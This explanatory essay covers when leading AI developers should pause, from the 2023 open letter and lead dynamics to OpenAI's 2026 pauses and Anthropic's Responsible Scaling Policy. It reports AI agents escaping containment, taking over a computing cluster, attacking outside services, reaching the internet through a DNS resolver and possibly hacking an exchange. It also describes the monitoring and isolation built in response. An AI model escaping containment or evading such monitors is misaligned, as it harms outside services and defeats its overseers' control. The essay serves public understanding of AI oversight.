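# When and for how long a leading AI developer should pause

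## What a pause stops and how a lead limits it

A pause in AI development is a deliberate stop to making AI systems more capable, or to using or releasing them, while work on their safety continues. Most proposals concern the leading developer, the company with the most capable system, because it usually encounters new capabilities, and any dangers they bring, first. Its lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match its current capability. People who want a pause disagree about which event or measured capability should trigger it and how long it should last, with some proposing weeks and others an indefinite stop.

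In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the count of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, asked the US government to help build the tools for "pacing" automated AI research. Pacing is milder than a pause because it limits how fast capability grows without stopping it, but the worry behind both is the same.

### Why anyone wants to stop

Safety work takes time, and AI capabilities may advance faster than it does. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith reduces the case for restraint to the condition that, at every stage, a company must have enough time before building its next system to make sure that system won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but writes for himself. The concern is that a system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers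 did not intend. This concern is greatest for superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves, but Carlsmith argues that it still matters how much time they have.

People already disagree about how much time is enough. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, thinks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now believes that an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland's group wants a pause as soon as possible, while Amodei (2026),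 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable" and asks only for a slower pace.

### One model, from plan to release

Before training a new model, a leading developer tests algorithms in small experiments, keeps the ones that work and reserves a data centre for the main run. The model first goes through pre-training, the largest stage, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. The company then makes the model useful by training it on coding, mathematics and long tasks, rewarding what works and shaping how it behaves. Much of a modern model's ability comes from this later training and from letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out early on that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs would produce more capable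 AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. A pause on pre-training alone would also miss those methods.

Testing overlaps with all of this. At some point the company's own staff begin to use the model in their work, which is called internal deployment. Later the company releases it to customers or the public. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. An employee of one leading company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made by himself. The imaginary model may therefore have helped to build its successor before its own release.

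A pause could begin at three points on this path:

- before training, with the data centre booked and the model not yet in existence;
- before deployment, with a finished model on the company's servers that nobody has put to work;
- when the company's models start to automate AI research, which in its full form means that AI systems do most or all of the work of building better AI systems.

Stopping before training is the safest choice in one plain sense. A model that doesn't exist can't escape, and nobody can steal it. The price is that safety researchers have only older models to study in the meantime. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a philosopher whose timing model generally favours a short pause after AGI exists over a long one before it, gives this price a lot of weight. (AGI here means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do.)

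"Before deployment" can mean before internal deployment or only before release. According to IFP, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pausing only at release would have been too late to prevent this. The evaluation nonprofit METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

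The start of automated AI research is a level of capability that a model can reach at any stage of its development. Suppose the imaginary model is halfway through its later training when a test shows that it can do nearly everything the company's research engineers do. The trigger has then been reached, even though release is still months away. The capability could also emerge gradually over several models, with no single one clearly crossing the threshold.

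Toner and colleagues treat automation as a matter of degree and arrange AI research as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. When they wrote in January 2026, tests existed for the two lower rungs, but they knew of none for the upper two. They also warned that there may be little evidence of progress on the upper rungs until shortly before full automation. This makes the trigger awkward to use, because the company may notice it late.

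There are still two reasons to put a trigger there. As AI systems take over more of the research, people understand and oversee less of it, and if progress speeds up, they also have less time to react to the results. The extreme case is the handoff, when people entrust AI systems with developing and aligning their successors. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI was not yet building its own successors without human direction, but that it could get there sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

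### What can stop and what carries on

A company can halt some of these activities, such as pre-training or release, and continue the others. In late 2026, Anthropic put off its next pre-training run by at least six weeks and kept its research going. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety.

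A developer can also pause internal deployment, or just one kind of it. Anthropic has promised to keep each new frontier model out of research on improving later models for the first 14 days after training, though staff may use it for other work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this promise almost too small to discuss. Research on algorithms, which goes on in small experiments and in people's heads, is probably the hardest of the four to halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) include it in their draft international agreement, which would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training.

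A delay to one activity can be much longer than the delay it causes to overall AI progress. Lifland reports that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks, with research continuing, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is a little higher. In the same forecasting model, the 14-day rule would push back full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation. Both estimates come from one model with wide uncertainty, and the finding that the 14-day rule causes the longer delay deserves more trust than the numbers. That ranking makes sense because a company that delays a run but keeps improving its methods can start the run later with better methods.

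Research continues even during the waiting period. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that researchers keep working with the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one.

During a pause, developers normally continue to serve existing models and do safety work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes nearly the simplest possible full stop, in which companies may, for a time, use their computing power only to run models for outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Companies would keep earning revenue, and none would train a frontier model. However, they might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

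This version's drawback is that it also stops safety research, at least the kind that needs large amounts of computing power. Exempting safety research would require a regulator to tell it apart from capability research, which the group expects to be very hard because most projects mix the two. The group suggests letting a company use a fixed share of its computing power for safety research if it publishes nearly all the code and results. A company that did capability research under that label would bear the full expense and help every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat.

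Progress that continues during a pause can create an overhang, a stock of hardware and methods that builds up while training is stopped and allows a sudden jump when it resumes. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets two conditions for a restriction on training compute to cause such a jump: the restriction must end suddenly or be evaded, and progress must be able to catch up with where it would otherwise have been. Progress can most obviously catch up if chips and algorithms keep improving while large runs are halted. Developers can avoid a sudden end by resuming training gradually.

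### Why a lead runs out

Now suppose the imaginary company has a four-month lead. If it pauses for three months and then resumes at the rival's speed, it will still be one month ahead. After a four-month pause, the rival will have caught up, and each further week of pause will put the company another week behind. Without a pause, the company would reach a given dangerous capability four months before the rival. Pausing alone can therefore delay that capability's arrival in the world by at most four months, however long the company waits, because the rival keeps working.

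Four months is also an optimistic estimate. Any estimate of a lead depends on a forecast of how fast the rival will move, and the lead shrinks if the rival's own models begin to speed up its research, or if the rival steals the leader's methods or trains on the outputs of the leader's models. The rival can still train on those outputs during a pause if the leader keeps serving its existing models.

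Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race." Burning a lead means slowing down without falling behind, which gains only as much time as the lead lasts. Dropping out means stopping even though others will pass. A company might still do that because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe, hopes to ease the pressure on other developers, or wants to put its resources into safety research that all developers can use. A pause can therefore still be worthwhile after a rival catches up, but it no longer keeps the company ahead, and the companies still racing continue to pose the risk that the pause was meant to address.

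Anthropic paused on a small scale when it held back the first Claude just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei says the choice had real commercial consequences but set the company's culture. He says one reason was that Anthropic did not want to be the one to start a race, but the race started anyway.

### When the rule binds rivals as well

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of pause, which differ mainly in who has to stop. In the first, the frontrunner alone pauses, giving up some or all of its lead. Bostrom finds this form relatively attractive because it needs no regulator or enforcement and is unlikely to become a permanent ban, since it ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is strong enough, that competitor might agree to halt too, extending the pause, but this becomes harder to sustain with each further company that reaches the same level. This form also requires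 the frontrunner to have a lead, and Bostrom puts the present one at a few months.

A government moratorium binds every company in one country, so domestic rivals are no longer a reason to restart. The country's lead over foreign developers then limits how long the pause can last. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about this form because solving coordination problems between private companies is one of the things states are for. The AI Futures Project adds that a US slowdown would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Bostrom is warier because a moratorium can last longer than it should, and one with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. He thinks rules that allow development once a system meets a safety standard might be better in theory, but the standard could be difficult to write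 precisely enough.

An international prohibition, the third form, would also stop the foreign rival, removing the time limit that the rival's progress sets on a pause. Supporters want this, but it worries Bostrom, who fears that a tightly enforced worldwide moratorium could lead to advanced AI being abandoned for good, or that the enforcement body could itself become oppressive. With loose enforcement, development would continue in the states least willing to cooperate. Bostrom does see room for a more limited pause. If American and Chinese projects were level, neither would have a lead to use up, but both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026. According to Fortune, the company backed a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped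 under the same conditions.

Whether anyone would keep such a bargain depends on what each side gains by breaking it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the usual view. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks this can make the problem look harder than it is. He gives an example with two countries, in which the chance of extinction is 50 percent if yours builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have a strong reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that.

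With those numbers, two careful countries can each have reason to stay stopped as long as the other does, and they most need confidence in each other. The numbers are invented, though, and the argument works only if both sides believe something like them. Carlsmith concedes that a government or company that doesn't take the danger seriously may rush whatever the others do, and might not even want an agreement to slow everyone down.

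## Pausing before the next training run: the 2023 open letter and the delays of 2026

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No company paused, though in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their training by weeks, for narrower reasons.

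### The letter of 2023

The proposed pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wrote that they did not want AI development in general to stop, only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models. They didn't say how to measure power. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so a rival would have struggled to show that its next training run stayed within the limit. A lab also can't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it.

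The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the main developers. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Independent experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted governments to create new regulators, track large stocks of computing hardware, establish liability for harm caused by AI, and fund safety research.

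That is a lot of work for six months, and the letter doesn't estimate how long any of it would take. Its argument is mostly about when to start the pause. OpenAI had written a month earlier that at some point developers might need independent review before starting to train future systems, and the signatories replied that the point had come. They called for a pause of at least six months but didn't say what should happen if the protocols were unfinished by then.

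Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, asked on his blog why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to start again. The most likely reason for choosing six months is that companies might conceivably have agreed to it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that spring that many people inside the labs wanted to slow down but that commercial pressure kept any one lab from doing so alone. Public pressure on all the labs at once was supposed to solve that problem.

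### Too short, or a mistake at any length

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long warned about superintelligence, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for Time magazine, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed. But he wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies.

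He roughly estimated how long a pause should last. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. That gives 30 years, sixty times the six months the letter requested. He also thought researchers would get no second attempt, because a fatal mistake with a superhuman system would leave nobody to learn from it.

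The 30 years shouldn't carry much weight as a forecast, because safety may not take a fixed fraction of the time that capability took, and AI systems might do much of the safety work. Yudkowsky knew that OpenAI was relying on AI to do that work, and he found this alarming. But his objection doesn't depend on the number. If the task is to make superintelligence safe, the length of the pause has to be based on some view of how hard that task is, and the letter didn't include one.

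Other critics thought any pause would be useless or harmful. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He thought only governments could realistically stop every team, and that it would set an awful precedent for them to halt a technology they didn't understand. He also thought people would lose the benefits of better AI in education and health care. Bill Gates told Reuters that he didn't understand who was supposed to stop, or whether every country would agree to stop. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought a six-month pause would simply benefit China.

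Schmidt's objection depends on the size of the American lead. Ng and Gates had the stronger practical point, because the signatories could not make anyone comply. Critics also raised the problem of overhang.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had a different complaint. The letter cited their well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, but they thought talk of all-powerful future AI drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic media. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability, which a halt to larger models would not provide. Their disagreement was about which harms matter most, so changing the length of the pause wouldn't have resolved it.

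### What the companies did in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. He agreed that safety work had to become more rigorous but thought the open letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, which raised safety issues that were left out of the letter.

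A pause on GPT-5 would therefore have changed little for OpenAI in those six months. The company announced only in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. If it had signed the letter, it could have claimed to be pausing while following its existing schedule. The same doubt about whether a pause was real came up again in 2026.

The request would have constrained Google more. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, a family of models intended to compete with the most capable ones, and in December it published results that put the largest version ahead of GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July and released its first chatbot in November.

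When the six months requested in the letter ran out, Tegmark told the Guardian again that no company could pause alone. The letter made the idea of a pause respectable enough to argue about in public, but it showed only that companies wouldn't stop voluntarily in response to a public request. OpenAI had no accident to explain that spring, and none of its models had crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds.

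### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also targeted four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Soon afterwards, OpenAI saw preliminary signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack, the signs about Astra, and rapid progress in the company's internal research as the reasons for slowing down.

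The company stopped different activities for different lengths of time:

- It immediately halted inference, meaning the running of a model to produce output, for frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
- It stopped reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of later training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
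- It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which was still waiting when the company published its account on August 18.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued in the meantime, partly to test whether the new safeguards worked. Many other Astra workloads were waiting to move into more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That order matters because stopping all inference also halts most safety experiments.

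The repairs were mostly engineering. OpenAI more strongly isolated any work that runs code written by a model, cut riskier work off from the internet, and began using its own models to attack these barriers continuously. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

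This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covers. Each monitored run now needs more computing power than it did in June, and will for as long as the company keeps the system, so some of the slowdown will outlast the pause.

OpenAI set a different condition for starting the largest run. It first wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but the August account gives no date and no score or test that would count as enough, so the company would judge for itself when to proceed. Still, this hold came closer than the two-week stop to what advocates of pausing have in mind, because it depended partly on how a future model was likely to behave and not only on a gap in containment.

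### Eleven days in September

The new defences failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. On September 20, during an information-search test, an agent that should have had no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. The agent sent queries through the resolver to a public chatbot. OpenAI published a technical report five days later. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes the incident as the first unauthorised internet access the company had acknowledged since July 20.

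OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and also stopped running them. Micah Carroll, who works there on preparing for AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference" for those models would stay off until the company had hardened its systems further. Reinforcement learning requires inference because the model has to produce attempts before they can be rewarded, and staff also need inference to use a model. Pre-training doesn't need it in the same way and may have continued.

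The company set two conditions for resuming, both of which Kahn quotes. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both conditions can be checked within days, and neither requires the company to show that its models have stopped trying to get out.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), work restarted on October 1, after 11 days. Radar Digital is a small outlet, but its count fits the date of the incident. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, so anyone dating it from the announcement would have thought the pause lasted more than a month. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that both reinforcement learning and internal use had resumed, after the company tightened its controls and barred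 all internet access during frontier training. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, attributes the original escape to a configuration error.

A total ban on internet access is less targeted than OpenAI's August remedy, which tried to isolate the riskier work, but it is probably better. The September agent got out through a service that nobody had thought of as a way to reach a chatbot, and a total ban leaves fewer such services to overlook. However, it also gives a model learning to search for information less to practise on.

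On September 28, in the middle of the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Under this rule, a run would stay stopped until its developer had made the case for it, rather than continuing until something broke, as training had in July and September.

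OpenAI treated full safety cases as a goal, and it was still writing the framework when it published those guidelines. It restarted training three days later. It can hardly have had a complete safety case by then, so it probably based the decision on the conditions in the technical report.

It is hard to judge from outside how much the September pause achieved. One agent sending messages to a chatbot is a much smaller failure than hundreds attacking a company, which might mean that the summer's work had helped. But Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, the same weekend as the escape through DNS. OpenAI had not responded to questions about the finding.

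### Anthropic puts off pre-training

In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the key paragraph, in which Amodei writes that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He denies that any incident, or credible worry about one, prompted the decision.

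The extra weeks are mainly for better protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) and improving alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to projects focused on alignment. The delayed model did not exist yet, and the models already on sale were unaffected, although headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety* (2026) could suggest otherwise.

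The announcement names two things to improve before the next training run starts, but sets no measurable level that either must reach. Anthropic set the standard and will decide whether it has met it, and the announcement gives no outside body a role in that decision. The words "at least" allow for a longer wait if the work goes badly.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a few months means three, six weeks is almost half the lead over an American rival. It is 12 to 23 percent of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese developers. Both fractions would be far smaller if Lifland's estimate of two or three days' real delay is about right. Moving 100 people out of capability work may well slow Anthropic more than the empty slot in the data centre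 does, depending on how many people remain in that work.

Some readers doubted that it was a pause at all. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and would spend the weeks on their later training, as it would have done anyway. As with GPT-5, outsiders can't see what the schedule would otherwise have been. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a false claim made so publicly would be egregious and that somebody inside would probably expose it. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but does less to rule out a delay that happened to be convenient.

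RogerDearnaley, commenting on the same post, gave a reason Anthropic might pause only briefly. Suppose a company thinks things will go well with 80 percent probability if it builds advanced AI first, and with 60 percent if a rival does. By its own estimate, pausing alone for so long that the rival takes over lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. A delay that leaves the company ahead avoids that loss and can raise the 80 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, and the argument depends heavily on the company's belief that it is safer than its rivals, which every company in the race could hold about itself.

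Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, is less charitable. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top," in which Anthropic adopts safe practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. Amodei admits that this works best when Anthropic is leading, and that its leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in a strategy that also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

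### What a few weeks can fix

Tegmark's claim that no company can pause alone now needs qualifying. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without a law or an agreement, and Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. But the pauses lasted two weeks, 11 days and at least six weeks, excluding a run that OpenAI held back in August for longer. They total about ten weeks, well under half of what the 2023 signatories wanted from every lab at once. Each was also shorter than the few months that, on Amodei's estimate, usually separate the American companies. So the claim could still be true of any pause long enough for a company to lose its place among competitors.

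Weeks seem to be enough for some repairs. In that time, engineers can close a network route, move work behind a stronger barrier or add monitoring, and test the result. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and spent that time and a good part of August on its defences, yet an agent still got through on September 20. The first pause may have been too short, but it is at least as likely that nobody can find every gap before running the system again. In that case, a longer pause would have helped less than the ability to notice an escape quickly and stop, which OpenAI also spent the summer building.

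Alignment is harder to fit into such a period. A company can get results from six weeks of training a model to be more honest or testing it in more situations. But no one has shown that six weeks is enough to make much progress on whether a much more capable successor will pursue aims that nobody intended, and neither company said it would be. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, and the delay to January rests on his belief that it is possible. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people, but called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

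The delays of 2026 also offer limited lessons about the 2023 proposal. None of them tested it, because none was meant to stop every route to a more powerful model. The signatories in 2023 had asked for "training" to stop without specifying a stage, and most people then took the word to mean the single enormous pre-training run. In 2026, OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning and internal use, where its agents had misbehaved. Anthropic postponed pre-training but could keep improving the models it had already pre-trained.

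January will be a somewhat better test. If Anthropic has secured its weights by then but is still unhappy with its alignment work, it will have to choose between keeping its schedule and meeting its new standard, with rivals at most a few months behind. Anthropic has already let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could find out whether it ever planned to start in November and what the data centre was used for instead, if Anthropic lets them investigate this and publish what they find.

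## Pausing when safeguards are not ready: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic postponed its pre-training run in late 2026, it did not name a measurable level of safety at which the run would go ahead. It had tried to settle such questions in advance in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy was a public commitment on how the company would handle models that could directly cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. If a model came close to a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards existed, Anthropic would stop training it or delay its deployment until they did. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy twice, and that promise is now much narrower.

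### The rule of 2023

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

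Each level required two kinds of safeguard. Containment measures, which at level 3 were mostly protections against theft of the model's weights, had to be in place before training could continue. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. The company defined "scaling" to include gains from better algorithms as well as more computing power, so it could not have avoided the rule by relying on better algorithms instead.

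The policy set no minimum or maximum length for a pause. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep serving its existing models during it.

### One alarm, worked through

Suppose a developer has tested a model and found no warning signs. The model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, is 1 unit. The developer now starts a training run that will reach 10 units. The 2023 rules required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so the developer tests again at 4 units and this time finds the warning signs for level 3.

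Anthropic wanted its tests to raise the alarm while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would become able to trigger the alarm just after a test at 1 unit of effective compute. The danger would then begin at around 6 units. By the next test, at 4 units, the developer could increase effective compute by only another 50 percent before reaching that point.

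If the level 3 containment measures are ready, the developer switches them on and continues without pausing. If they aren't, it stops training and checks whether the alarm was false. After a false alarm, it has to write better tests and update the policy before it resumes, which might take a few weeks.

After a real alarm, the developer stays at 4 units until the measures exist. If it lacks security good enough to keep criminal groups from stealing the weights, and engineers need seven months to build it, the pause lasts seven months, or twelve if they run into trouble and need that long. The developer must also define level 4 and its warning signs before going on.

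The finished model must then pass a separate test before anyone can use it. Leading experts spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously harmful help from it, and the model passes only if they fail.

The months here are invented, but nobody could have given real figures in 2023. Anthropic wrote that meeting the requirements for the higher levels might take research breakthroughs, in which case a pause could have lasted for years or never ended. Anthropic also controlled every step of the procedure. It ran the tests, decided whether an alarm was false, and could amend the rules with its board's approval.

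### How the conditions moved

Anthropic never announced a pause under this rule. It put the level 3 safeguards into force in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models added little risk of chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards were ready in time. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into giving dangerous help than they would otherwise have been. Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. If he is right, the prospect of a pause did some good even though no pause happened.

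The company met the conditions, but it also changed them. In the same month, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. This argument is reasonable, but a company that has promised to wait for a condition can shorten the wait by relaxing the condition, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making the promise easier to keep.

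The tests were also less exact than the sixfold margin suggests. Anthropic (2026), in its public log of changes to the policy, admits that during the first year its tests in one field were not explicitly designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the time between routine checks from three months to six.

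### An exception for careless rivals

The 2023 policy said that Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions in one kind of emergency, and only after consulting governments. In that emergency, a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, would be scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening the restrictions. Anthropic wrote that the danger posed by other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

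Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the first text of version 2, widened the exception to cover other AI developers' actions. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger openly and to press the US government for regulation.

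This was a large change, because a developer is far more likely to face a competitor with weaker safeguards than a rogue state about to destroy the world. From then on, Anthropic's promise to pause depended partly on its rivals' behavior, although many people still treated the promise as unconditional.

### Version 3 drops the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separated what the company planned to do regardless of what others did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the strictest safeguards in the second group and said it could not commit to following them unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as dropping a pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research.

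In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The company grades itself on the goals, and missing one doesn't oblige it to stop anything.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said that one company might be unable to meet some of the old requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

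Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had given up pausing altogether. Version 3.1, on April 2, stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic correctly called this a clarification, since it could already choose to pause without saying so in the policy. The 2026 delay falls under that freedom.

### When Anthropic says it would still delay

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change these commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

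One of Anthropic's promises applies if it has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic commits to burning a lead but not to dropping out of the race.

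The other promise applies when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs.

That leaves out the most likely case for a leading developer, in which a careless rival is close behind. Because American rivals are usually so close together, Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else will soon catch up. One careless competitor is also enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. In this case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

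Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report if the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead largely because rivals would pose much of that risk anyway.

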